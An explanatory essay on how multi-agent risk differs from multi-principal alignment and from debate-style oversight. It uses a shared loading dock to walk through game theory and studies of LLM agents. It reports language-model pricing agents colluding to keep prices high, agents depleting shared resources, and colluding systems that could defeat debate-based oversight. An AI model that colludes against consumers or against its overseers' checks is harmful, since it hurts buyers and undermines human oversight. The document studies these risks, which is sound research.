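# How multi-agent risk differs from multi-principal alignment and from alignment methods that use several agents

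## What are the three things called "multi-agent" in AI safety?

AI safety is the field that looks for technical ways to prevent harm from AI systems, especially severe harm from advanced ones. Writers in the field use "multi-agent" for three different subjects. Multi-agent risk, or interaction risk, is harm that arises when several AI agents interact, or that becomes much worse or different in kind because they do. Multi-principal alignment is the problem of making AI act acceptably for several people or organisations who want different things. Multi-agent alignment techniques, such as debate, use several AI systems to help one human overseer. Progress on one of these subjects may not advance the others. For example, a debate that exposes a false answer doesn't stop two honest agents from getting in each other's way.

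Part of the confusion comes from the word "agent". In game theory, an agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, including people. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) apply the word to humans, machines and organisations. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) count at least four agents when two self-driving cars meet: the two cars and their two passengers. In this sense, a single AI system that serves a dozen people is a multi-agent problem.

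### Agents, principals and alignment

In a narrower usage, an agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting with some autonomy, and its principal is the person, group or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the two words in roughly this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they admit that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

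"Alignment" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, it is the degree to which an agent acts on its principal's values and preferences. In the wide sense, an aligned system does what is good or beneficial, regardless of who gives the orders. Hammond and colleagues observe that the narrow sense has become dominant, while earlier authors and some current ones use the wide sense. The difference matters when a principal wants something harmful. For example, an agent that obeys an order to ruin a competitor is well aligned in the narrow sense but badly aligned in the wide sense. From here on, "alignment" has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

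Even the narrow sense of "alignment" becomes less clear when more people or systems are involved. Critch and Krueger write that it is fairly clear what it means to align one system with one person, but much less clear what it means to align one system with several people who disagree. With several systems, "aligned" could also mean either that each system serves its own principal or that the systems together serve everybody. Delegation, in which one or more humans hand over a task to one or more AI systems, has an obvious meaning for any number of parties, so they built their account on it. They also suspected that people would agree more easily on what counts as misalignment than on what counts as alignment, since nearly everyone can name outcomes worse than the present.

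### Three problems at one loading dock

Suppose two delivery firms, Arden and Birch, share a loading dock. AI can be involved in at least three ways.

In the first version each firm has its own booking agent. Arden's agent does what Arden wants and Birch's agent does what Birch wants. Both go for the eight o'clock slot, or each grabs a block of slots it may not need so that the other cannot have them, and the trucks end up standing in the street. Neither agent has disobeyed anybody. This clash is a case of multi-agent risk. Hammond and colleagues apply a simple test of scope: if a risk could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, they leave it out. Had Arden's agent booked midnight slots because it misread its instructions, the trouble would have been the same without Birch, and it would count as ordinary misalignment. The clash needs both agents. (Agents can also do harm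 by cooperating too well, as when two firms' pricing agents keep prices up together.)

In multi-principal alignment, one agent serves several parties whose wishes conflict. If a single agent replaced the two booking agents and gave out slots to every firm that uses the dock, it would have no second agent to clash with. But Arden wants early slots, Birch wants long ones, and a small firm that comes twice a week wants the big two not to crowd it out. The agent can't obey every firm, because their orders contradict each other. Somebody has to decide how much each firm's wishes count, and the agent's allocations will reflect some answer to that whether or not anyone chose it openly.

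In the last version, a dock manager has a plan for moving drums of solvent through the dock at night and cannot tell whether it is safe. She has one AI system argue for the plan and another argue against it, and then she decides. There is one human and one question, and the second AI system is there because she hopes an opponent will bring out flaws she would have missed. This is a multi-agent alignment technique. It belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for a human to judge unaided. Hammond and colleagues describe such schemes as "implicitly multi-agent". They are connected to interaction risk because many of them depend on the systems having different objectives, and two systems that collude can defeat the purpose.

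### Shared and opposed interests

How the dock's users get on depends heavily on how far their interests agree. Game theorists distinguish three settings:

- In a common-interest setting, whatever is better for one party is better for all of them.
- In a zero-sum setting, one party's gain is always the other's loss.
- In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' goals partly agree and partly conflict.

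Here is an example of the mixed case with invented numbers. Each agent can book eight or nine o'clock, and each cell gives the minutes of delay, first for Arden and then for Birch.

| | Birch books 8:00 | Birch books 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden books 8:00** | 60, 60 | 0, 20 |
| **Arden books 9:00** | 20, 0 | 80, 80 |

If both agents book eight o'clock, both firms lose an hour. If Birch's agent moves to nine, Arden's delay falls from 60 minutes to zero and Birch's falls from 60 to 20. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The new arrangement is on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement, because the only way in the table to spare Birch its 20 minutes is to delay Arden. So the firms agree that they should book different slots but disagree about who should get the better one.

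If both trucks belonged to one firm that cared only about total delay, the agents would have a common interest. Either way of splitting the slots would cause 20 minutes of delay in total, but the agents would still have to settle on the same split. If the two firms were instead competing for a fixed number of dock minutes, with nothing else at stake, every minute Arden gained would be a minute Birch lost, so the setting would be zero-sum.

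Pure conflict is rarer than one might expect. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 simplest games, in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have some interest in common. A third player makes pure conflict even harder to sustain, because two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the other. A count of possible games is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in life, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare there too. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that serve different users well to both cooperate and compete, much as people do in society.

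The argument the manager set up is an odd case on this scale. Arden's and Birch's agents are in conflict because their principals are, but the two systems arguing over the solvent oppose each other only because the manager assigned them opposite sides. The manager would be worse off if they stopped opposing each other.

### Counting humans and AI systems

The best-known classification is a grid that Critch and Krueger drew up to organise 29 research directions by their possible bearing on human extinction. It sorts every case of delegation first by the number of human stakeholders and then by the number of AI systems, so "multi/single" means several humans and one AI system. The dock has an example for every cell.

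| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: Arden and its booking agent | Single/multi: the manager and two arguing systems |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: the allocator and all the firms | Multi/multi: Arden, Birch and their two agents |

Counting stakeholders and AI systems takes some judgement. A whole institution can be one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like a single person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds. If Arden's dispatchers and accountants start sending the booking agent contradictory orders, a single/single case becomes a multi/single one, even though the software hasn't changed. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when they run on physically or virtually separate units, with fast connections within each unit and comparatively slow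 ones between units. They grant that it is sometimes useful to view such a collection as a single composite system, but they object to always doing so because it hides the work of dividing up tasks and of balancing each unit's independence against the group's performance.

Single/single is the simplest of the four cells, but Critch and Krueger doubt that powerful AI would stay in it for long. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone finds a way for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will probably have incentives to acquire or share control of that system, its creators or other institutions will have incentives to replicate what it can do, or both.

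They describe four routes to having more principals or more agents. Suppose Arden has a booking agent so good that its trucks never wait. Two of the routes add principals. Birch and the dock's owner will want a share in the agent, or at least a say in how Arden uses it, and people inside Arden who worked together happily while the project seemed unlikely to succeed may find that they never agreed on what the agent was for. The other two add agents, because the company that wrote the agent can earn more by selling copies, and rival developers who have seen it work have good reason to build their own.

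This argument rests on incentives, not data, and its wording is suitably cautious. An incentive to copy a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will copy it, and secrecy or law might keep the system under one party's control for a while. The half of the thesis about copying looks stronger. As Hammond and colleagues note, software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances. In 2025 they still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but they cited groups that already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to military commanders.

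Even if the thesis is right, the multi/multi case may not need special technical tools, since people might manage the many systems by ordinary agreement. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that this could work. Countries signed the treaty, which banned ozone-destroying CFCs, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As evidence against it, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from trading algorithms that competing parties had deployed in the same market. Fourteen years is quick for a treaty, but the crash was over in an afternoon, and agents that act at machine speed look more like the crash. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether such agreements will be enough, and they recommend working on multi/multi problems in advance as a precaution.

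They also warn that a breakthrough in single/single delegation can itself create a multi/multi situation, because its developers may release several systems at once, each for a different customer. The people who designed those systems will have studied the case of one human and one machine. At the dock, this would mean two excellent booking agents, each tested by its makers on a dock with no other agents.

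### What the count leaves out

The grid shows how many AI systems there are, but not why there is more than one. The manager's argument, in which the manager brought in a second AI system as a check, falls under single/multi. If Arden alone runs three agents, one for the trucks, one for the dock slots and one for the forklifts, and they keep undoing each other's bookings, that also falls under single/multi, even though here the systems cause the problem by interfering with one another.

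Critch and Krueger's discussion of single/multi delegation covers both multi-agent risk and alignment methods that use several agents. They warn that many machines serving one human could fail to coordinate, with side effects such as pollution or excessive energy use. They also propose hierarchies of AI middle managers that oversee other AI systems and send readable reports up to humans, which they present as a natural answer to scalable oversight. Grouping the two does no harm for their purpose, which was to sort research by who delegates to whom. It misleads only readers who take "multi" in the second position as a sign of multi-agent risk, because they will classify debate as a risk when it is meant to reduce risk.

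Interaction risk also occurs in more than one cell. The conflict between Arden and Birch is multi/multi, while the conflict among Arden's three agents is single/multi. Hammond and colleagues think that a single/multi arrangement, in which one principal deploys several agents on a joint task, is perhaps the most likely way for common-interest settings to arise in practice.

### Horizontal and vertical coordination

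Dafoe and colleagues divide the subject differently. They call a coordination problem "vertical" when there is a clear principal whose wishes take priority over the machine's, as with Arden and its booking agent and most of the pairs that alignment researchers study. A problem is "horizontal" when there are several principals and everyone's preferences should count, as with Arden and Birch, with or without AI.

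Work on the vertical problem aims to make the agent want what the principal wants or, failing that, to keep it under control. If alignment succeeds completely, principal and agent have a pure common interest, which is an edge case in the study of cooperation. On the horizontal problem, Dafoe and colleagues take the parties' basic preferences as given and ask how they can still reach a good outcome, so the central topics become bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. They expect cooperation to move from people to their AI agents as AI improves. Today Arden's dispatcher might ring Birch's dispatcher about a slot. Later the two agents would settle it between themselves, and they would need the bargaining skill the dispatchers had.

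This distinction separates the manager's argument from the clash. The manager's problem is vertical because she is the only principal, however much the two systems argue with each other. But the same test makes the problem with Arden's three quarrelling agents vertical too, because they have only one principal, even though the failure is between the agents. It also groups the clash with the allocator as horizontal, since both involve several firms that want different things.

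Dafoe and colleagues draw another distinction that helps separate those two. Researchers can take the perspective of an individual and ask how one party can do better among others, or take the perspective of a planner and ask what arrangement would serve the whole population. Birch's engineers take the individual perspective when they teach their agent to negotiate for a slot, while whoever designs the allocator has to take the planner's. The two distinctions match only loosely, because a planner can also work on the clash, for example by setting a rule that no firm may hold more than two slots before nine. The agents would still belong to Arden and Birch, and each would still book for its own firm within the rule.

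## What can go wrong between agents that each serve their own principal well?

Arden's and Birch's booking agents can each do exactly what their firm wants and still leave both firms' trucks waiting in the street. Neither agent could produce this clash alone, so it meets Hammond and colleagues' criterion for inclusion in their report.

The test doesn't always give such a clear answer. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the researchers checked how much had survived by using factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The researchers present this as an error that grows as AI systems pass text along a network. But the same model wrote every version, so a single system that kept revising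 its own draft would presumably lose the facts too.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate or to compete.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Two agents of one firm might miscoordinate even if both care only about getting all its trucks unloaded.

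Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals fail to cooperate. The term covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, so it includes wars and lawsuits, but also the overfishing of a lake by people who aren't hostile to each other. In one of the report's examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which serves the user very well but keeps other diners from getting a table.

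Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping their prices high together. It can happen without secret messages, and perhaps without intent, because a pricing algorithm may learn that high prices are more profitable.

### Two obedient agents at the dock

Suppose that every morning each agent either waits its turn at the dock or rushes its truck to the bay. The table shows how good the result is for each firm, with Arden's number first. Higher numbers are better, unlike in the earlier table, which showed delays.

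| | Birch waits | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Arden rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Arden's agent doesn't know what Birch's agent will do, so it considers both possibilities. If Birch waits, Arden gets 3 by waiting and 4 by rushing. If Birch rushes, Arden gets 0 by waiting and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for Arden either way, so an agent that acts on Arden's preferences will rush. The same reasoning applies to Birch's agent, so both rush and each firm gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had waited.

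Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More loyalty to the principals wouldn't help, because Arden's owner would make the same choice in her agent's place. A promise wouldn't help much either. If Birch's agent announced that it would wait, Arden's agent would still do better by rushing, and Birch's agent would do better by breaking its word. Sourbut and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure such failures separately from misalignment.

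Testing one agent at a time would miss the problem. Arden's engineers could put their agent in a simulated dock where the other trucks follow a fixed pattern. The agent would rush, get the highest possible score against that pattern, and pass.

One can dispute the argument when the two agents are copies of the same model. Each copy might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, which leaves 3 each or 1 each as the real options, so it should wait. Some decision theorists accept this reasoning, and Hammond and colleagues list it among their research directions. Others reply that Arden's choice doesn't cause Birch's, so Arden still does better by rushing. Even if the reasoning is sound, it works only when the agents are alike and know it, which two rival firms can't count on.

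Repetition gives the agents a better solution. Suppose they meet every morning, and each waits until one of them rushes, then rushes every morning after that. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one point tomorrow. An agent that keeps waiting earns 3 every morning, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that rushes earns 4 once and 1 every morning after that, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good whenever δ is 1/3 or more, so agents that value future points enough can both keep waiting.

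The patience that lets two trucking firms share a dock also lets two sellers overcharge their customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for two sellers who keep their prices high. The threshold is the extra profit from undercutting the rival once, divided by the difference between the full profit from undercutting and the profit in a price war. With the dock's numbers, this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3.

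### How the failures come about

Alongside the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can bring about failures whatever the agents' exact goals:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs to know.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in the links between agents, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
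- Selection pressures: training, or the choices of developers and users, favours agents with harmful habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large networks of agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

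The list isn't exhaustive, and the factors overlap. The dock shows how some of them work.

Limited information can end the cooperation between the two agents, which depends on each noticing when the other rushes. Suppose Arden's agent sees only half of Birch's rushes because some happen at the far gate. Half the time, Birch's agent can take its 4 points and go back to earning 3 the next morning. Under the formula that Keppo and colleagues give for imperfect monitoring, the minimum discount factor at which Birch's agent keeps waiting rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would wait if every rush were visible, but here it rushes. Once Arden's agent catches it, both firms drop to 1 point a morning.

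Selection can make the dock worse even if no individual agent changes. Suppose many firms have agents that meet at random, with no memory of past meetings, and let w be the share of agents that wait. A waiting agent earns 3w on average. A rushing agent earns 4 when it meets a waiter and 1 when it meets another rusher, for an average of 3w + 1, which is always one point more than a waiter earns. If firms replace agents that earn less with copies of agents that earn more, the waiters slowly disappear and the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1, though no firm intended this.

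Feedback loops can be much faster. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both offered a biology textbook for about 24 million dollars. As an invented example, suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the other has better reviews and always charges 30% more. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so a 30-dollar book passes 24 million dollars in the 54th round. Either rule looks sensible against a rival with a fixed price, because it makes one adjustment and stops.

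The textbook incident did no harm, but the 2010 flash crash wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in 15 minutes. The cause of the crash is also less clear. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms did not start it, though researchers widely accept that the algorithms made it worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

### A clash of driving conventions

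In a small experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Another model described road scenes to both, and each then chose an action. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the untuned models.

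The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers had picked two rules that clash. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often real cars would fail, since cars sold in India will normally have learned Indian rules. It does support the narrower claim that two agents can have the same goal, each be competent by its own standard, and still fail the first time they meet. Each car would have passed a test among drivers from its own country. Specialisation caused the failures here, since the general-purpose models mostly succeeded.

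### Petrol stations and artificial sellers

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with just two stations. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, gives the 28% as a rise in prices, which would be a far bigger effect. The figure probably refers to margins, since Keppo and colleagues also describe the study as measuring margins.

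Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations used an algorithm. As *Algorithmic collusion* explains, they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals, so they may have misclassified some stations. The comparisons between markets are more persuasive than the inference about any one station. A station without local competitors gained nothing from adoption, and in a two-station market nothing happened if only one adopted. If the algorithms had merely been better at predicting demand, the lone stations should have gained too. These lone stations amount to a real-world test of a single agent, and that test showed no problem.

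Agents built on language models show the same pattern in the laboratory. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of collusion that used GPT-4 price-setters. The researchers first tested candidate models as the only seller in a market, then chose GPT-4 for the two-seller experiment because it did well alone.

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar check on their own agents, which used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Working alone, the agent came within 1% of the most profitable price without knowing how demand worked. They then had agents compete for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each set-up. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own seller's profit, and the patient ones gave weight to future rounds. They compared the resulting prices with the competitive price of $1.47, at which neither of two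 sellers could gain by changing its price for one round.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

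Two patient agents settled on a price of about $1.80, close to the $1.92 that a monopolist selling both products would charge. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned the need to avoid a price war. Both agents followed their instructions, and both sellers did well at the buyers' expense.

Some of the other results in the table are more reassuring. Keppo and colleagues stress that collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience or in what they could see, and real competitors differ in many such ways. But a difference in model size barely mattered, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller didn't protect against collusion either.

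Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Undercutting is so tempting there that most ordinary pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents kept prices high against each other when they set one price per round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices. Agents that instead received a summary and set new probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the results to diverge.

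When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of agents, prices didn't always settle. One agent would post a high price, the other would learn to sell just below it, and occasionally the first would cut its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both prices stayed above cost. The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they warn competition authorities that, besides inspecting an agent's prompt and the model behind it, they would need to know how the firm runs the agent and whom it competes with.

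Communication between agents can also lead to collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a simulated market in which both buyers and sellers were language-model agents, mostly GPT-4.1. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made sellers collude sooner and more strongly. A test of a single seller would not reveal these effects, because it would have no other seller to talk to.

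### Shared resources

Agents that share a resource can do harm by failing to cooperate, whereas in markets the harm comes from cooperating. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in much larger groups. They asked each model to write a strategy in plain English for a user who was either selfish or public-spirited, and then turn it into code. With 512 coded strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, they could fill groups of up to 256 players without calling the model at every move.

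In one of their three games, a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. The group always gains from a contribution, but the contributor's loss grows with the size of the group.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. They scored the results on a scale from 0% (the worst total the group could get) to 100% (the best).

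| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games, under selection pressure similar to that at the dock. An agent that follows its user's selfish instructions is aligned in the narrow sense, so this is conflict between aligned agents.

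Agents can also do badly together without being selfish. When 64 Gemini strategies harvested a common resource, they reached only half of the possible score, although all had public-spirited instructions. This looks more like miscoordination or poor strategy than selfishness. In groups of four, Gemini had done well in this game with any mix of selfish and public-spirited strategies. Neither an ordinary single-model benchmark nor a test with four agents would have revealed the weakness.

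Because each strategy in Willis and colleagues' study is a piece of code, a developer can run it against every possible sequence of moves by its opponents and see what it does, without simulating a whole society. This tests one agent at a time but takes other players into account. The study has considerable limits. Players had only two moves, couldn't talk and couldn't change strategy halfway, and the researchers used inexpensive models at a low reasoning setting to save money. They present their results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

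### Would more capable agents coordinate better?

Most of these experiments used small or older models, so one could object that the problem will fade as AI improves. A more capable driving agent would notice which country it was in, and more capable fishing agents would foresee the collapse of the lake.

Hammond and colleagues accept much of this for miscoordination. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce its plan and the others can adjust. Better communication and better models of other agents should remove many failures, but some would remain where agents have only a split second to act or can't exchange enough information.

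They don't think the argument applies to conflict and collusion, which greater capability may even make worse. At the dock, a cleverer agent would only see sooner that rushing is to its advantage. Private information causes similar trouble in bargaining. If Birch's agent doesn't know how much Arden would pay for a slot, it may risk asking a high price and lose a deal that would have suited both. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the agent's reason to take that risk, or Arden's reason to hide what it would pay.

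The available evidence mostly supports them, though it is thin. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably bring cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have given up nothing by doing so. The second finding is a reason not to be too optimistic about miscoordination either. On collusion, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that sellers with automatically improved prompts held their prices more steadily than sellers with ordinary prompts, and kept colluding in markets that were new to them. More skilled agents did collude better in this case, though their added skill came from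 better prompts rather than a better model.

The objection partly holds where agents meet repeatedly. Far-sighted agents can cooperate at the dock, and Hammond and colleagues grant that advanced AI could help to settle conflicts by searching for better deals, monitoring agreements or mediating. It might also make promises that others can verify. But sellers who want to keep prices high could use most of the same abilities, and agents that meet only once would still need a reason to wait. The dock's owner could give them one by fining each rush two points. Against a rival that waited, an agent would then get 2 for rushing and 3 for waiting. Against a rival that rushed, it would get −1 for rushing and 0 for waiting, so the same selfish agents would both wait.

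## Can failed cooperation be told apart from misaligned agents?

When trucks stand idle outside the dock, the booking agents may want something other than what their firms want, or they may be loyal to their firms but fail to cooperate with each other. These problems need different remedies but produce the same queue. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a mathematical model that separates the two.

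In a delegation game, several principals each send one agent to act for them, and only the agents make choices. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem when the agents fail to work well together. Either problem can arise because the parties want different things (poor alignment) or because they are bad at getting what they want (poor capability). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the measures are independent, meaning that any combination of values occurs in some game.

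### Comparing an agent with its principal

Raw payoffs are a poor basis for comparison, because different numbers can express the same preferences. Arden values the four outcomes of the dock game at 3 (both wait), 0 (only Birch rushes), 4 (only Arden rushes) and 1 (both rush). An agent that scored them 35, 5, 45 and 15 would always make the same choices as Arden, even between gambles, because each of its scores is ten times Arden's plus five.

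The model therefore standardises utilities first. In their simulations, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average from each payoff, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Arden's payoffs average 2, so subtracting leaves 1, −2, 2 and −1, which are then divided by √10. The agent's larger scores end up as the same four numbers. *STARC* (2023) uses a similar procedure to compare the reward functions of single systems.

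Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two standardised lists. It is 1 if the agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if their preferences are exactly opposed. Two unrelated sets of preferences score about 0.29, rather than 0.5 as one might expect.

Every outcome counts towards the distance, including outcomes the agents would never choose. Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only likely outcomes, but which outcomes are likely depends on how capable the agents are, and they wanted to keep alignment separate from capability.

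### Two ways to leave the trucks idle

Welfare regret is the gap between the best total outcome a group could have had and the one it got. Sourbut and colleagues calculate it separately for agents and for principals, using average payoffs. The paper standardises utilities before comparing preferences, but the dock examples below sum the original payoffs because that is easier to follow.

Suppose first that each agent scores the outcomes exactly as its firm does, so that both rush. The firms get 2 points in total out of a possible 6, a loss of 4, even though neither agent is misaligned. The paper proves that in some prisoner's dilemmas, perfectly aligned and individually rational agents lose almost the whole difference between the worst and best conceivable totals.

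Suppose each agent has a third action, keeping its truck away. A firm whose truck stays away gets 0, and a truck that has the dock to itself earns its firm 4. Each agent scores every outcome as its firm does, except that it gives an empty dock 5, perhaps because a designer rewarded it for short queues. Both agents keep their trucks away, and neither has a reason to change, since sending its truck would score only 4. The agents' total is 10, the highest they can reach, so they have cooperated perfectly and their regret is 0. The firms get nothing and lose all 6.

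Each of these agents agrees with its firm on eight of the nine outcomes, but its individual alignment is only about 0.58. Better cooperation would have solved the problem in the first example, but here it makes things worse. Agents that were bad at cooperating might have ended up rushing, which would at least have earned the firms 2.

Failed cooperation and misalignment can occur together. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road, and they cause congestion if they choose the same one. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. That leaves the cars 2 points short of their best total and the passengers 5 points short of theirs, partly because one passenger would rather see the beach. If the cars cooperated and took different roads, their total would be the same whichever car took the beach road, but the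 passengers would get their best total of 10 in one case and only 6 in the other.

### Measuring cooperation

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff, and gives more weight to agents whose payoffs vary more. The score is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences and 0 if the game is zero-sum. Two loyal agents in the original dock game score about 0.11.

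Low collective alignment limits what even perfect cooperation can achieve. Each firm's favourite outcome is worth 4 to it, so the ideal total would be 8, but the best available total is 6 because the firms can't both have their favourite. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the ideal and best available totals. This limit shrinks as collective alignment rises and reaches zero when alignment is perfect.

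But high collective alignment doesn't guarantee cooperation. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, except that the player who named it gets a small bonus and the other pays a small penalty. Their payoffs are almost the same in every outcome, but each wants to name slightly less than the other, so the only stable result is for both to name the lowest sum allowed. With enough sums to choose from, collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the players miss out on nearly all the money they could have earned. Hammond and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that aligned agents can still come into conflict if their principals' interests diverge, and the proof shows that even a tiny divergence can be enough.

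The remaining two measures concern capability. Individual capability is how well an agent does given what the others are doing, on a scale from its worst available payoff to its best. Collective capability is how much of the loss from selfish incentives the agents avoid. At the dock it is 0 if loyal agents both rush and 1 if they both wait. The score doesn't depend on whether they avoid the loss through promises, norms or institutions.

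These definitions are hard to reconcile. When both agents wait, each could have gained a point by rushing, so each seems to have an individual capability of 0. Sourbut and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating individual capability as something agents show when they act alone. They also argue that in a true prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to do but defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities wouldn't be in one. This is consistent, but it means the measure records successful cooperation without explaining how it comes about.

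### Why calibration matters

Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfect alignment and perfect capability would give the principals a Pareto-efficient outcome, but could not prove that this outcome would maximize their total welfare.

The reason is that alignment doesn't depend on the scale of an agent's payoffs, but the agents' total does. Suppose Birch's agent multiplies all of Birch's payoffs by ten. Its preferences are still Birch's, so its alignment is 1. The agents' total is 3 + 30 = 33 if both wait, and 0 + 40 = 40 if Arden's agent waits and Birch's rushes. Agents that cooperate perfectly will therefore have Birch's agent rush every time. Birch then gets 4 and Arden gets 0, which is Pareto-efficient but 2 points short of the firms' best total.

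Calibration is how closely each party's weight in the agents' cooperation matches its weight in the principals' total. For each principal and its agent, the calibration ratio is the size of the principal's payoffs divided by the size of the agent's, where size is the number used to standardise them. Here the ratio is 1 for Arden and 1/10 for Birch. If all the ratios were equal, the outcome with the highest total for the agents would also have the highest total for the principals.

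Sourbut and colleagues accept that it may seem odd to add up the payoffs of machines, which may have no welfare in the ordinary sense. They use the weights in the sum to describe the trade-offs that cooperating agents make. The weights might come, for example, from the principals' instructions or from the rate at which agents exchange one good for another, and they need not be fair.

### The bound on the principals' regret

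The paper's main theorem combines these measures into an upper limit on D, the principals' welfare regret per principal:

D ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(e − f) + (1 − CC)(b − e)] + R

- The misalignment term, (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ), adds up the misalignment of every pair. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of pair i, Mᵢ is the size of that principal's payoffs, and n is the number of pairs. K is a constant that converts a distance across all outcomes into a limit on the disagreement about any single outcome.
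- The cooperation term, r[(e − f) + (1 − CC)(b − e)], limits the agents' own regret. CC is their collective capability and b is the best average payoff they could reach. The letter e stands for the worst average at which no fully rational agent would want to change its action, and f for the worst average once agents make mistakes. The factor r, which lies between the smallest and largest calibration ratios, converts the result to the principals' scale.
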